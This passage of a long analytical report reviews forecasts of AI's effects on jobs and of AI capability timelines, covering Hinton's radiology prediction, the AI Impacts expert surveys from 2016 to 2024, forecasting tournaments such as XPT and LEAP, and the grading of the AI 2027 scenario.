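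A better test would compare similar workers whose jobs differ mainly in how much of the work AI can do. The American and Danish findings on exposed workers come closer to this but conflict. Companies in the two countries may use AI differently, or American employers may be cutting junior jobs for other reasons.

AI can also lead to job losses without doing any of the work itself. Broady and colleagues cite a count of 300,749 job cuts that American employers announced in the first four months of 2026, as technology companies spent more on AI. The firm that produced the count suggested that even where AI was not replacing a job, spending on AI was taking the money for it. Employment figures would not distinguish a programmer laid off to pay for a data centre from one replaced by a chatbot.

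### Why use lags behind capability

Most jobs contain many tasks, and automating nearly all of them is much easier than automating every one. If a job had ten tasks, and a machine had an independent 90% chance of being able to do each, the chance that it could do all ten would be 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. When machines take over some of a job's tasks, employers tend to give workers more of the remaining ones. BLS gives the example of lawyers, who may spend less time reviewing documents and more on other, possibly new, tasks.

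A single occupation's name also covers many kinds of work. Some estimates of jobs at risk from self-driving trucks counted three million drivers, but that total included people who sell goods from their vans. Only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers around town rather than long distances on motorways.

Growing demand can outweigh the labour that a machine saves, as it has in radiology. The labour bureau's article describes how this could happen in warehouses. If robots make online shopping cheaper, people may order so much more that the industry hires more workers, even though each warehouse needs fewer. This depends on the service. Hinton thinks call centres are the opposite of radiology, because nobody will complain about their phone bill more often just because complaining is easier. He expects AI to replace all call-centre staff.

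His interviewer at Big Technology countered that, according to companies selling AI for customer service, the software handles simple requests such as password resets, and the remaining workers have longer and more useful conversations with customers. These companies have an interest in sounding harmless. Still, the number of American customer service workers grew by 32% between 2008 and 2018, when websites and automated phone menus were already taking over simple requests.

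Liability slows adoption most where mistakes are expensive. If an AI misses a tumour or approves fraudulent accounts, someone has to pay, and courts and insurers know how to deal with a doctor or an auditor who made the decision. A hospital may therefore keep a radiologist on every scan even after a machine has become more accurate on average, partly so that someone can take responsibility.

Companies also have to rearrange their work before a machine is much use. Frey and Osborne describe how the robot maker Kiva stuck bar codes on the warehouse floor to avoid the hard problem of finding a path through it. This meant redesigning the warehouse around the robots. Offices face a similar problem when the information an AI needs is spread over old databases, private emails and the memories of long-serving staff. People may also resist new technology. In 2011 the British government scrapped a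 £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors opposed it, though the technology was far simpler than AI.

Frey and Osborne listed cheap labour, regulation and public resistance as reasons automation might be slower than they estimated. These caveats appear near the end of a long paper, and most people who quoted the 47% figure left them out.

### Late or wrong

Hinton has replied to his critics that radiologists are losing the work of reading scans, but much more slowly than he expected. He still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with people consulted on a few tricky cases, but he says he doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

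The history of telephone switching gives this argument some support. The first automatic telephone exchange opened in Indiana in 1892, but the Bell System didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978. For decades the number of operators kept growing because Americans were making so many more calls. In 1920, the employment figures would have supported a claim that automatic switching had failed to replace operators, but it later did replace them.

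Demand can't rise forever, either. According to the labour bureau's article, if online shopping stops growing while automation continues, growth will no longer protect warehouse jobs. Radiology jobs could lose the same protection once hospitals have cleared their queues. The white-collar figures suggest that companies often shrink their workforce by not replacing people who leave, so the early job losses would involve few layoffs and be easy to miss.

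Hinton gave a deadline in his 2016 forecast, so people can say that he missed it. His more recent forecast that "In the end, AI will be doing nearly all the scans" has no deadline, so it couldn't be proved wrong even if radiologists stayed fully employed for another fifty years. His other recent forecast is only slightly better. It does have a date, since Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*, reports that he expected AI to gain the ability in 2026 to "replace many other jobs". But AI could have that ability without any employer using it.

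A more useful forecast would name a measurable outcome and a date. For example, Hinton could forecast that by 2035 AI will read most American chest X-rays without a radiologist looking at them, or that the number of radiology trainees will have halved by then. The first would test his view of the technology, and the second would test his original advice. Either could easily come true without the other.

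## What researchers said when asked again, 2018 to 2024

Hinton revised his forecast after seeing what had happened in hospitals. AI researchers in general could revise theirs in five surveys between 2018 and 2024. By the last survey, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving had moved from 2061 to 2042. In summer 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was still 2060.

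In their 2018 survey at three conferences, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what share of paid human tasks machines could do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% within five years and 60% within ten. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do 90% of these tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. They expected the step from 90% to 99% to take 25 years, as long as reaching 90%, so changing the definition from "almost every task" to "every task" can move a forecast by decades.

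In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group of researchers and re-surveyed some who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The team had changed the definition to cover almost every task, so that date isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' dates. But a team member pointed out, in a discussion of *2022 ai expert survey results*, that the returning respondents got exactly the same questions as in 2016. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas the forecasts that followed gave much earlier dates. The group was small and the change is not statistically significant, but it is rare evidence of how the same researchers changed their minds.

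### The dates since 2016

AI Impacts repeated its own survey three times:

| Survey | People | HLMI, 50% chance | Years away | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

As in 2016, each date is the point where the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure as 2059, then moved it by a year after small changes to its code and data cleaning. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026, so the forecasts predate most of the progress of the past two years.

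Forecasts shifted most between 2022 and 2023. The questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the organisers invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two and added seven new tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the extra venues made no notable difference to opinion, so the most likely cause of the shift is the news rather than the change in respondents. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google and Anthropic released competitors, and thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI.

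The shift also appears in the plain median answers, before anyone fits or averages a curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the medians for 2023, which can be set beside those from 2016:

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until an even chance of HLMI | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Years until an even chance of full automation | 90 | 70 |
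| Chance of full automation within 20 years | 0.01% | 2% |

Forecasts for individual tasks hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The dates for 21 of the 32 original milestones became earlier and 11 became later, with an average change of one year. Researchers now expected machines to be able to do everything much sooner than they had before, but expected most of the specific tasks in the survey only slightly sooner. This is partly because most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates couldn't get much earlier. It is still odd that the answers to the vaguest question changed the most.

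The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked whether researchers really expected machines to do everything better than people and then sit unused for generations. The organisers had told respondents to ignore adoption in both questions, so taken literally the answers make little sense. But the organisers suspect that some people read "full automation" to mean actual use, or thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. They also told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If the two groups had different events in mind, their dates don't contradict each other.

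In 2023 the organisers again asked the full-automation group to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics drew the most answers, with 91, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and proving famous theorems. The respondents may still be right about the last few jobs in those fields, since an occupation can be mostly automated before it is fully automated, but they seem to have overestimated how hard it would be to automate work they knew well.

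### The 2022 milestone forecasts

AI Impacts kept all 32 milestones in the 2022 survey, including those that AI had already reached. Only 45 of the respondents had also taken part in 2016. Alexander had been amazed by the accuracy of the first group, and was dismayed by the second. These are the nine milestones he counted as reached by June 2023:

| Milestone | Reached | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 |
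|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | late 2020 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | late 2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
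| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

All nine milestones arrived before the dates forecast in the 2022 survey, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. The true count is probably higher. Alexander's table of the 2016 forecasts also lists the new-angle video as reached in 2021 and speech transcription in 2022, but his table for the 2022 survey marks both as not yet reached. The 2022 respondents had forecast both for 2027.

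Poker is the strangest case, because a program had beaten leading professionals three years before the survey, yet respondents still put the milestone five years in the future. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so taken the question to mean something harder. The form did allow an answer of zero, and a few respondents gave it.

Alexander tested that excuse with five milestones that, according to his judges, ChatGPT was the first system to meet. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, so these could not be called trick questions. Respondents had put the milestones four, five, five, nine and ten years away, much as they did other hard problems, although the correct answer under the survey's definition of feasible was zero years.

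Respondents also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would manage the tasks. Alexander put the correlation between the predicted and actual order at between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Respondents expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players before it managed any other task, but no program has yet been shown to do so.

With three more years of evidence, the 2022 group's forecasts look better than they did to Alexander. The group made its largest revisions in mathematics, where it moved its forecast for the Putnam contest from 2051 to 2027 and its forecast for new theorems from 2066 to 2037. AI reached the Putnam milestone in 2025 and, on a reasonable reading, the theorem milestone in 2026. Both 2022 forecasts were too late, but they were far closer than those made in 2016.

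The group also did reasonably well on milestones that were still in the future. AI had not reached 21 of the 32 milestones by the end of 2022. It has since clearly reached five of those 21, or eleven if every undecided case counts. This roughly matches the forecasts. Respondents had put most of the 21 either five or ten years away, which implies that AI would reach between a quarter and a half of them in a little over four years. Their worst errors were about what AI could already do, or was about to do, in the year they were answering. This may be because a researcher who specializes in computer vision has no more reason than anyone else to know how good poker programs are.

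### A fixed distance in time

Alexander's explanation for the contrast between the two groups starts from Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Thirty years is near enough to interest the audience, but far enough away that nobody asks which current research will get there, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then. Alexander thought forecasters also have standard estimates for smaller problems, such as six years for one that is hard but not hopeless, so he suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky.

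He tested this on the 32 milestones. The predicted dates would have stayed the same between the two surveys if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and moved six years later if they had a fixed number of years in mind. The median shift was three years later. The average was only about one year later, because the dates for the two mathematics milestones and the best-selling novel moved much earlier. Of the 32 dates, 27 became later.

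Researchers seem to have chosen between a few round numbers, with some moving down to the next one in 2022, so the three-year figure may not reflect a compromise between the two theories. In 2022, 16 of the 32 median dates were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. Eight milestones went from exactly ten years away in 2016 to exactly five in 2022, so their predicted dates slipped by one year. Three others were exactly ten years away in both surveys, so their dates slipped by six.

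The later surveys are a harder test of the theory, and its simple form fails. If researchers had kept HLMI 38 years away, as in 2022, the forecast date would have moved to 2061 in the 2023 survey and 2062 in the 2024 survey. Instead it moved earlier, to 2047 and then 2042. Forecasts for the 32 milestones should also have moved a year later between 2022 and 2023, but on average they moved a year earlier.

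A looser version of the theory remains possible. People may have a fixed number of years in mind for each level of difficulty, and ChatGPT may have made human-level AI seem less difficult, so "forty years" became "twenty". The median answers from people who named years were exactly forty in 2016 and exactly twenty in 2023, as this version predicts. But it can explain any change in the forecasts as a change in how difficult the task seems. Its one testable prediction is that in a period without exciting news, the forecast dates would move later by about a year every year, and there has been no such period since 2022.

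### A Millennium Prize problem by 2054

One task fits the fixed-distance theory well. In 2023 AI Impacts added a question about solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2050, 27 years away and later than for any other task on the list. In the December 2024 survey the median was about 2054, according to Todd. The date had moved roughly four years later in little more than a year, while the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier. Some of the delay may come from the way each figure was calculated, but there is no sign that researchers thought a solution was getting closer.

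OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the month AI Impacts published the forecast. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November. The researchers had expected a solution to one of these problems to take about thirty years, but it took less than two.

They had some warning, because Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Two years earlier, most language models had struggled with school algebra. But a contest problem has a known answer that a good student can find in a few hours, so in December 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that the same methods would work on problems no one had solved, and to give the event a low chance by 2026. Putting the 50% chance three decades away was much less defensible, given how quickly contest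 scores had been rising.

The answer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task, including mathematics, better than human workers by 2042, but expected one of these problems to remain unsolved for another 12 years. Both answers could be right, because human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, and a machine that was only slightly better might also have failed. But a machine that beats the best mathematicians can be copied thousands of times and work without stopping. Most respondents probably never compared the two answers, and many never saw both questions. In 2023 each person saw only four of the 39 tasks. If the organisers did the same in 2024, about 160 people gave a date for the mathematics problem.

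### Who answers

The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and then 10% in 2024. AI Impacts says this is normal for such a large survey. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the 2024 invitation went to 19,874 addresses, so the response rate was close to the expected one. The sample could still be biased, because nine in ten people didn't reply.

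Most of the argument about bias concerns the survey's questions on risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that critics thought the wording of the question about human extinction encouraged the idea. They also criticised the organisers' connections to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. If people worried about AI were more likely to reply, the survey would overrepresent their views.

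AI Impacts has several good answers to the charge that its survey was biased. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so very few can have quit because they objected to the questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up on the third. Safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which gives a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers. Grace responds to the suggestion that the survey was biased to please funders by writing that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000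 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose.

Respondents' optimism about AI is a bigger worry for the forecast dates than their fear of it. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may over-represent researchers who are hopeful about their field's potential, and the replies alone can't rule this out. But a bias that stayed the same in every round would make all the dates too early without changing them between rounds. The mix of respondents would have had to change enormously to explain a shift from 2060 to 2042 in about two years, and the check on the new venues in 2023 found no such change.

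One change in who responded probably made the dates later. The organisers find researchers through published papers, and the companies building the most advanced models have been publishing less. According to Portfolio, the organisers think that staff at those companies are under-represented. Leaders of the top labs expect much faster progress than the typical expert does, and if their employees broadly agree, including more of them would have made the 2024 dates earlier. Those employees would also have had a commercial interest in optimism and better knowledge of what unreleased models could do.

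The organisers also dropped 23% of the 2,052 replies in 2024, after finding that they had invited some people by mistake. Removing those people was sensible, but the exclusion is a weakness by AI Impacts' own standard. A year before publishing, it had listed the exclusion of 20% of replies among the weaknesses of a competing survey.

Most respondents had rarely thought about the questions, and a larger sample can't fix that. Alexander points out that many of them had designed a vision program or helped a robot arm assemble cars, and had no worked-out view of when machines would do everything. In such cases people make up an answer on the spot, and small changes of wording can change it a lot. In the 2023 survey, for example, the organisers asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing progress or research effort. Suspiciously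 many people answered 0% or 100%, which the organisers took as a sign that some had misunderstood.

AI Impacts had tested its questions by asking volunteers to think aloud while answering, which should catch the worst confusions. It doesn't claim that the forecasts are very reliable. Grace defends them as rough estimates from relatively well-informed people, and argues that governments already guess about AI's future whenever they decide how strictly to regulate it. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but it does little to justify quoting the 2042 forecast without the 2098 forecast from the same group of researchers.

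### How to combine the answers

Even with the same replies, the organisers' method of combining them can move the result by decades. Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results using the median of everyone's probabilities instead of the average, and also merged the HLMI and full-automation answers into one forecast:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
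| Full automation, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His merged date of 2073 is 26 years later than the headline date of 2047. The choice of method therefore matters twice as much as the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 that made the news. (His figure of 2110 for full automation differs a little from the published 2116.)

The average and the median differ because the researchers disagree strongly. Suppose five people give chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 90% that something will happen by 2040. The two optimists pull the average up to 31%, but the median is only 5%. For a much later year, the five might say 10%, 95%, 99%, 100% and 100%. One sceptic then pulls the average down to about 81%, while the median is 99%. Averaging therefore gives more weight than the median does to the chance that something happens very soon or very late. The year 2843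 comes from a minority who think full automation probably won't happen for centuries, if ever.

Adamczewski also replaced the smooth curves that AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers, because those curves can't always pass through all three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The replacements matched each person's answers more closely but barely changed the combined dates.

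He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average here, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines years or probabilities. He is more confident about merging the two questions, since he found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the much later date for full automation. Merging stops readers from picking whichever date they prefer. But if one group was thinking about what machines could do and the other about what employers would use, 2073 combines answers to different questions, and few researchers may believe that date.

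Adamczewski's most useful suggestion is to show how much the researchers disagree. In his merged figures, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

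## Experts compared with other forecasters, 2021 to 2026

AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers, so its results can't show whether anyone else would have forecast better. Since 2021, several organisations have asked specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public the same questions about AI. All three groups underestimated progress on most questions about what AI could do, though the specialists were usually slightly more accurate than the others.

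### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each one. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results:

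| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given almost no chance to scores as high as the first two. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was too soon. His group had created the benchmark, and at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond AI's abilities.

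The timing exaggerated the forecasting error. Google's Minerva model scored the 50.3%, and Google released the result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best score was about 7%, so if Google had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecast for 2025 would still have been about three years too late.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made some of them look surer than they were. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% in 2026, four years later. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, thought he would have given high scores more weight if the website had been better. Even so, he was 90% sure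 that the result would still have exceeded his 95th-percentile forecast.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that both results fell well within his range. The MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly lower than he expected, and the MMLU score was slightly higher. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were far too low on MMLU for the second year in a row. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

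### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader comparison between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and encouraged them to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chance that each group had put on AI doing as well as it did:

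| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If forecasters are well calibrated, figures like these should average about 50% over many questions, because results should exceed their median forecast as often as they fall short of it. Four questions are too few to prove a bias, especially when the same language models produced most of the results. Still, both groups gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance.

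Some of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing about recent results. Steinhardt found that in the first round they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they hadn't heard that Minerva had already passed 50%. The specialists didn't make this mistake. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that evidence of the same skill on technical questions is limited.

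Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small and not statistically significant. Most of the questions were not about AI benchmarks, and the specialists' greater optimism made them less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

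Specialists in AI and green technology both expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate about green technology, which didn't. The AI specialists' advantage may have come as much from enthusiasm for their field as from knowledge of it.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

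The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty events a 5% chance. If none happens, her Brier score is 0.0025, while someone who always says 0% gets a perfect 0. Even if one happens, as she would expect, she scores 0.0475 and the other person 0.05, so scores on such questions show little of a forecaster's skill. Other questions were about quantities that change slowly, and it is hard to improve on a forecast that continues the trend. A forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong for every AI outcome in the table.

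Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, but none that they beat a forecast that extended the trend. By 2026, AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

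### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a standing panel about AI every month. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, includes more than 330 computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. Members of the public and 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the superforecasters as people who either ranked among the most accurate 2% in an earlier government-backed tournament or were certified by the company Good Judgment.

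Many of the deadlines are at the end of 2026 or later, but AI has already exceeded several of the forecasts. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026.

Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but far too low. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 it scored 94%, close to what he had expected for 2030.

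On the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median specialist expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The panel finished answering on 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon afterwards scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so scores move in large steps. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be 8 out of 15. Even allowing for a few lucky solutions, the specialists' forecast for 2030 was much too low.

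**Time horizons.** METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be before a model becomes unreliable. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in minutes.

When the panel began answering in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among specialists, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year, and in October that looked about right.

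The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. Specialists gave a median answer of 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, and one new model had just doubled the record. The superforecasters' date therefore looks more plausible than the specialists', a reversal of the pattern in 2022.

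Someone who follows AI closely can also underestimate its progress. The Planned Obsolescence forecasts from January 2026 included a full-year forecast of the time horizon at which models succeed half the time. By early March, it already looked clearly too low.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, though in October he still expected the result to fall within his range. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

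Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that specialists did somewhat better, and that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His comparison covers the questions he found most telling, and he had been arguing since March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Forecasts for the end of 2026 may already have proved too low, but none can yet have proved too high. This matters little for FrontierMath, where the gap is enormous, but more for the overall impression that everyone was too cautious. Todd himself notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

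### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

Errors were more balanced in a tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the crowd's forecasts were no more likely to be too low than too high, but it underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its economic forecasts were also slightly high, though not by enough to rule out chance.

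Those overestimates are less informative than the benchmark results. Prieto thinks the worst errors about computing arose because supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners temporarily raised the price of graphics chips. The number of papers over six months may depend mostly on when conference deadlines fall. He was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had really underestimated benchmark results, but didn't assume they would keep doing so, since they could learn from the experience. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

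Another group did well on benchmarks a year ahead. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after a new model) | 40% | 40.7% |
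| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 55% (71.7% after a new model) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
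| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much earlier than the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys. Their accuracy on the first two rows shows that forecasters could avoid underestimating progress on benchmarks. But within the group, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

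Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved, partly because the $4.7 billion starting point included an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. The true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the true total would have given only $19.2 billion.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The forecasts most often criticized as too fast came from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario includes enough numbers for the AI Futures Project to grade its accuracy over time.

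The pace of progress is the time the scenario predicted for an event divided by the time it actually took. If the scenario has something happening after six months and it takes nine, the pace is about 67%. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion when the scenario came out to $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had a leading company reaching that value in June, so the pace was less than 50%.

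The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were on schedule compared with the original model, but at 66% of the predicted pace compared with a graph that contained an error.

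The result also depends on the method of averaging. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought less important than what AI could do. Their reason is sensible, and averaging by category also made their own scenario look worse.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, raises the range to 70–90% and uses 75% in its calculations. The new range isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the graders had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been too high. The largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI. The graders also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario. The scenario's forecast of the largest AI company's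 revenue in September 2026, however, was too low. Todd compares the forecast of $38 billion with about $65 billion for Anthropic.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's AI progress by a factor of 1.7. They based this on METR's recent estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and its guess that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The result was five months ahead of the scenario, whereas earlier gradings had found progress behind the scenario on this measure. Less than three months before, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of reaching a factor that high by November below 4%.

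One of the best-known forecasts of fast AI progress now looks too slow on the measure its argument depends on most. The evidence is weaker than a benchmark score, because it concerns one company and METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier percentages also measured how far AI had come since April 2025, while the new estimate measures how fast it is moving now, so AI could have been behind the forecast then and still be advancing faster than forecast now.

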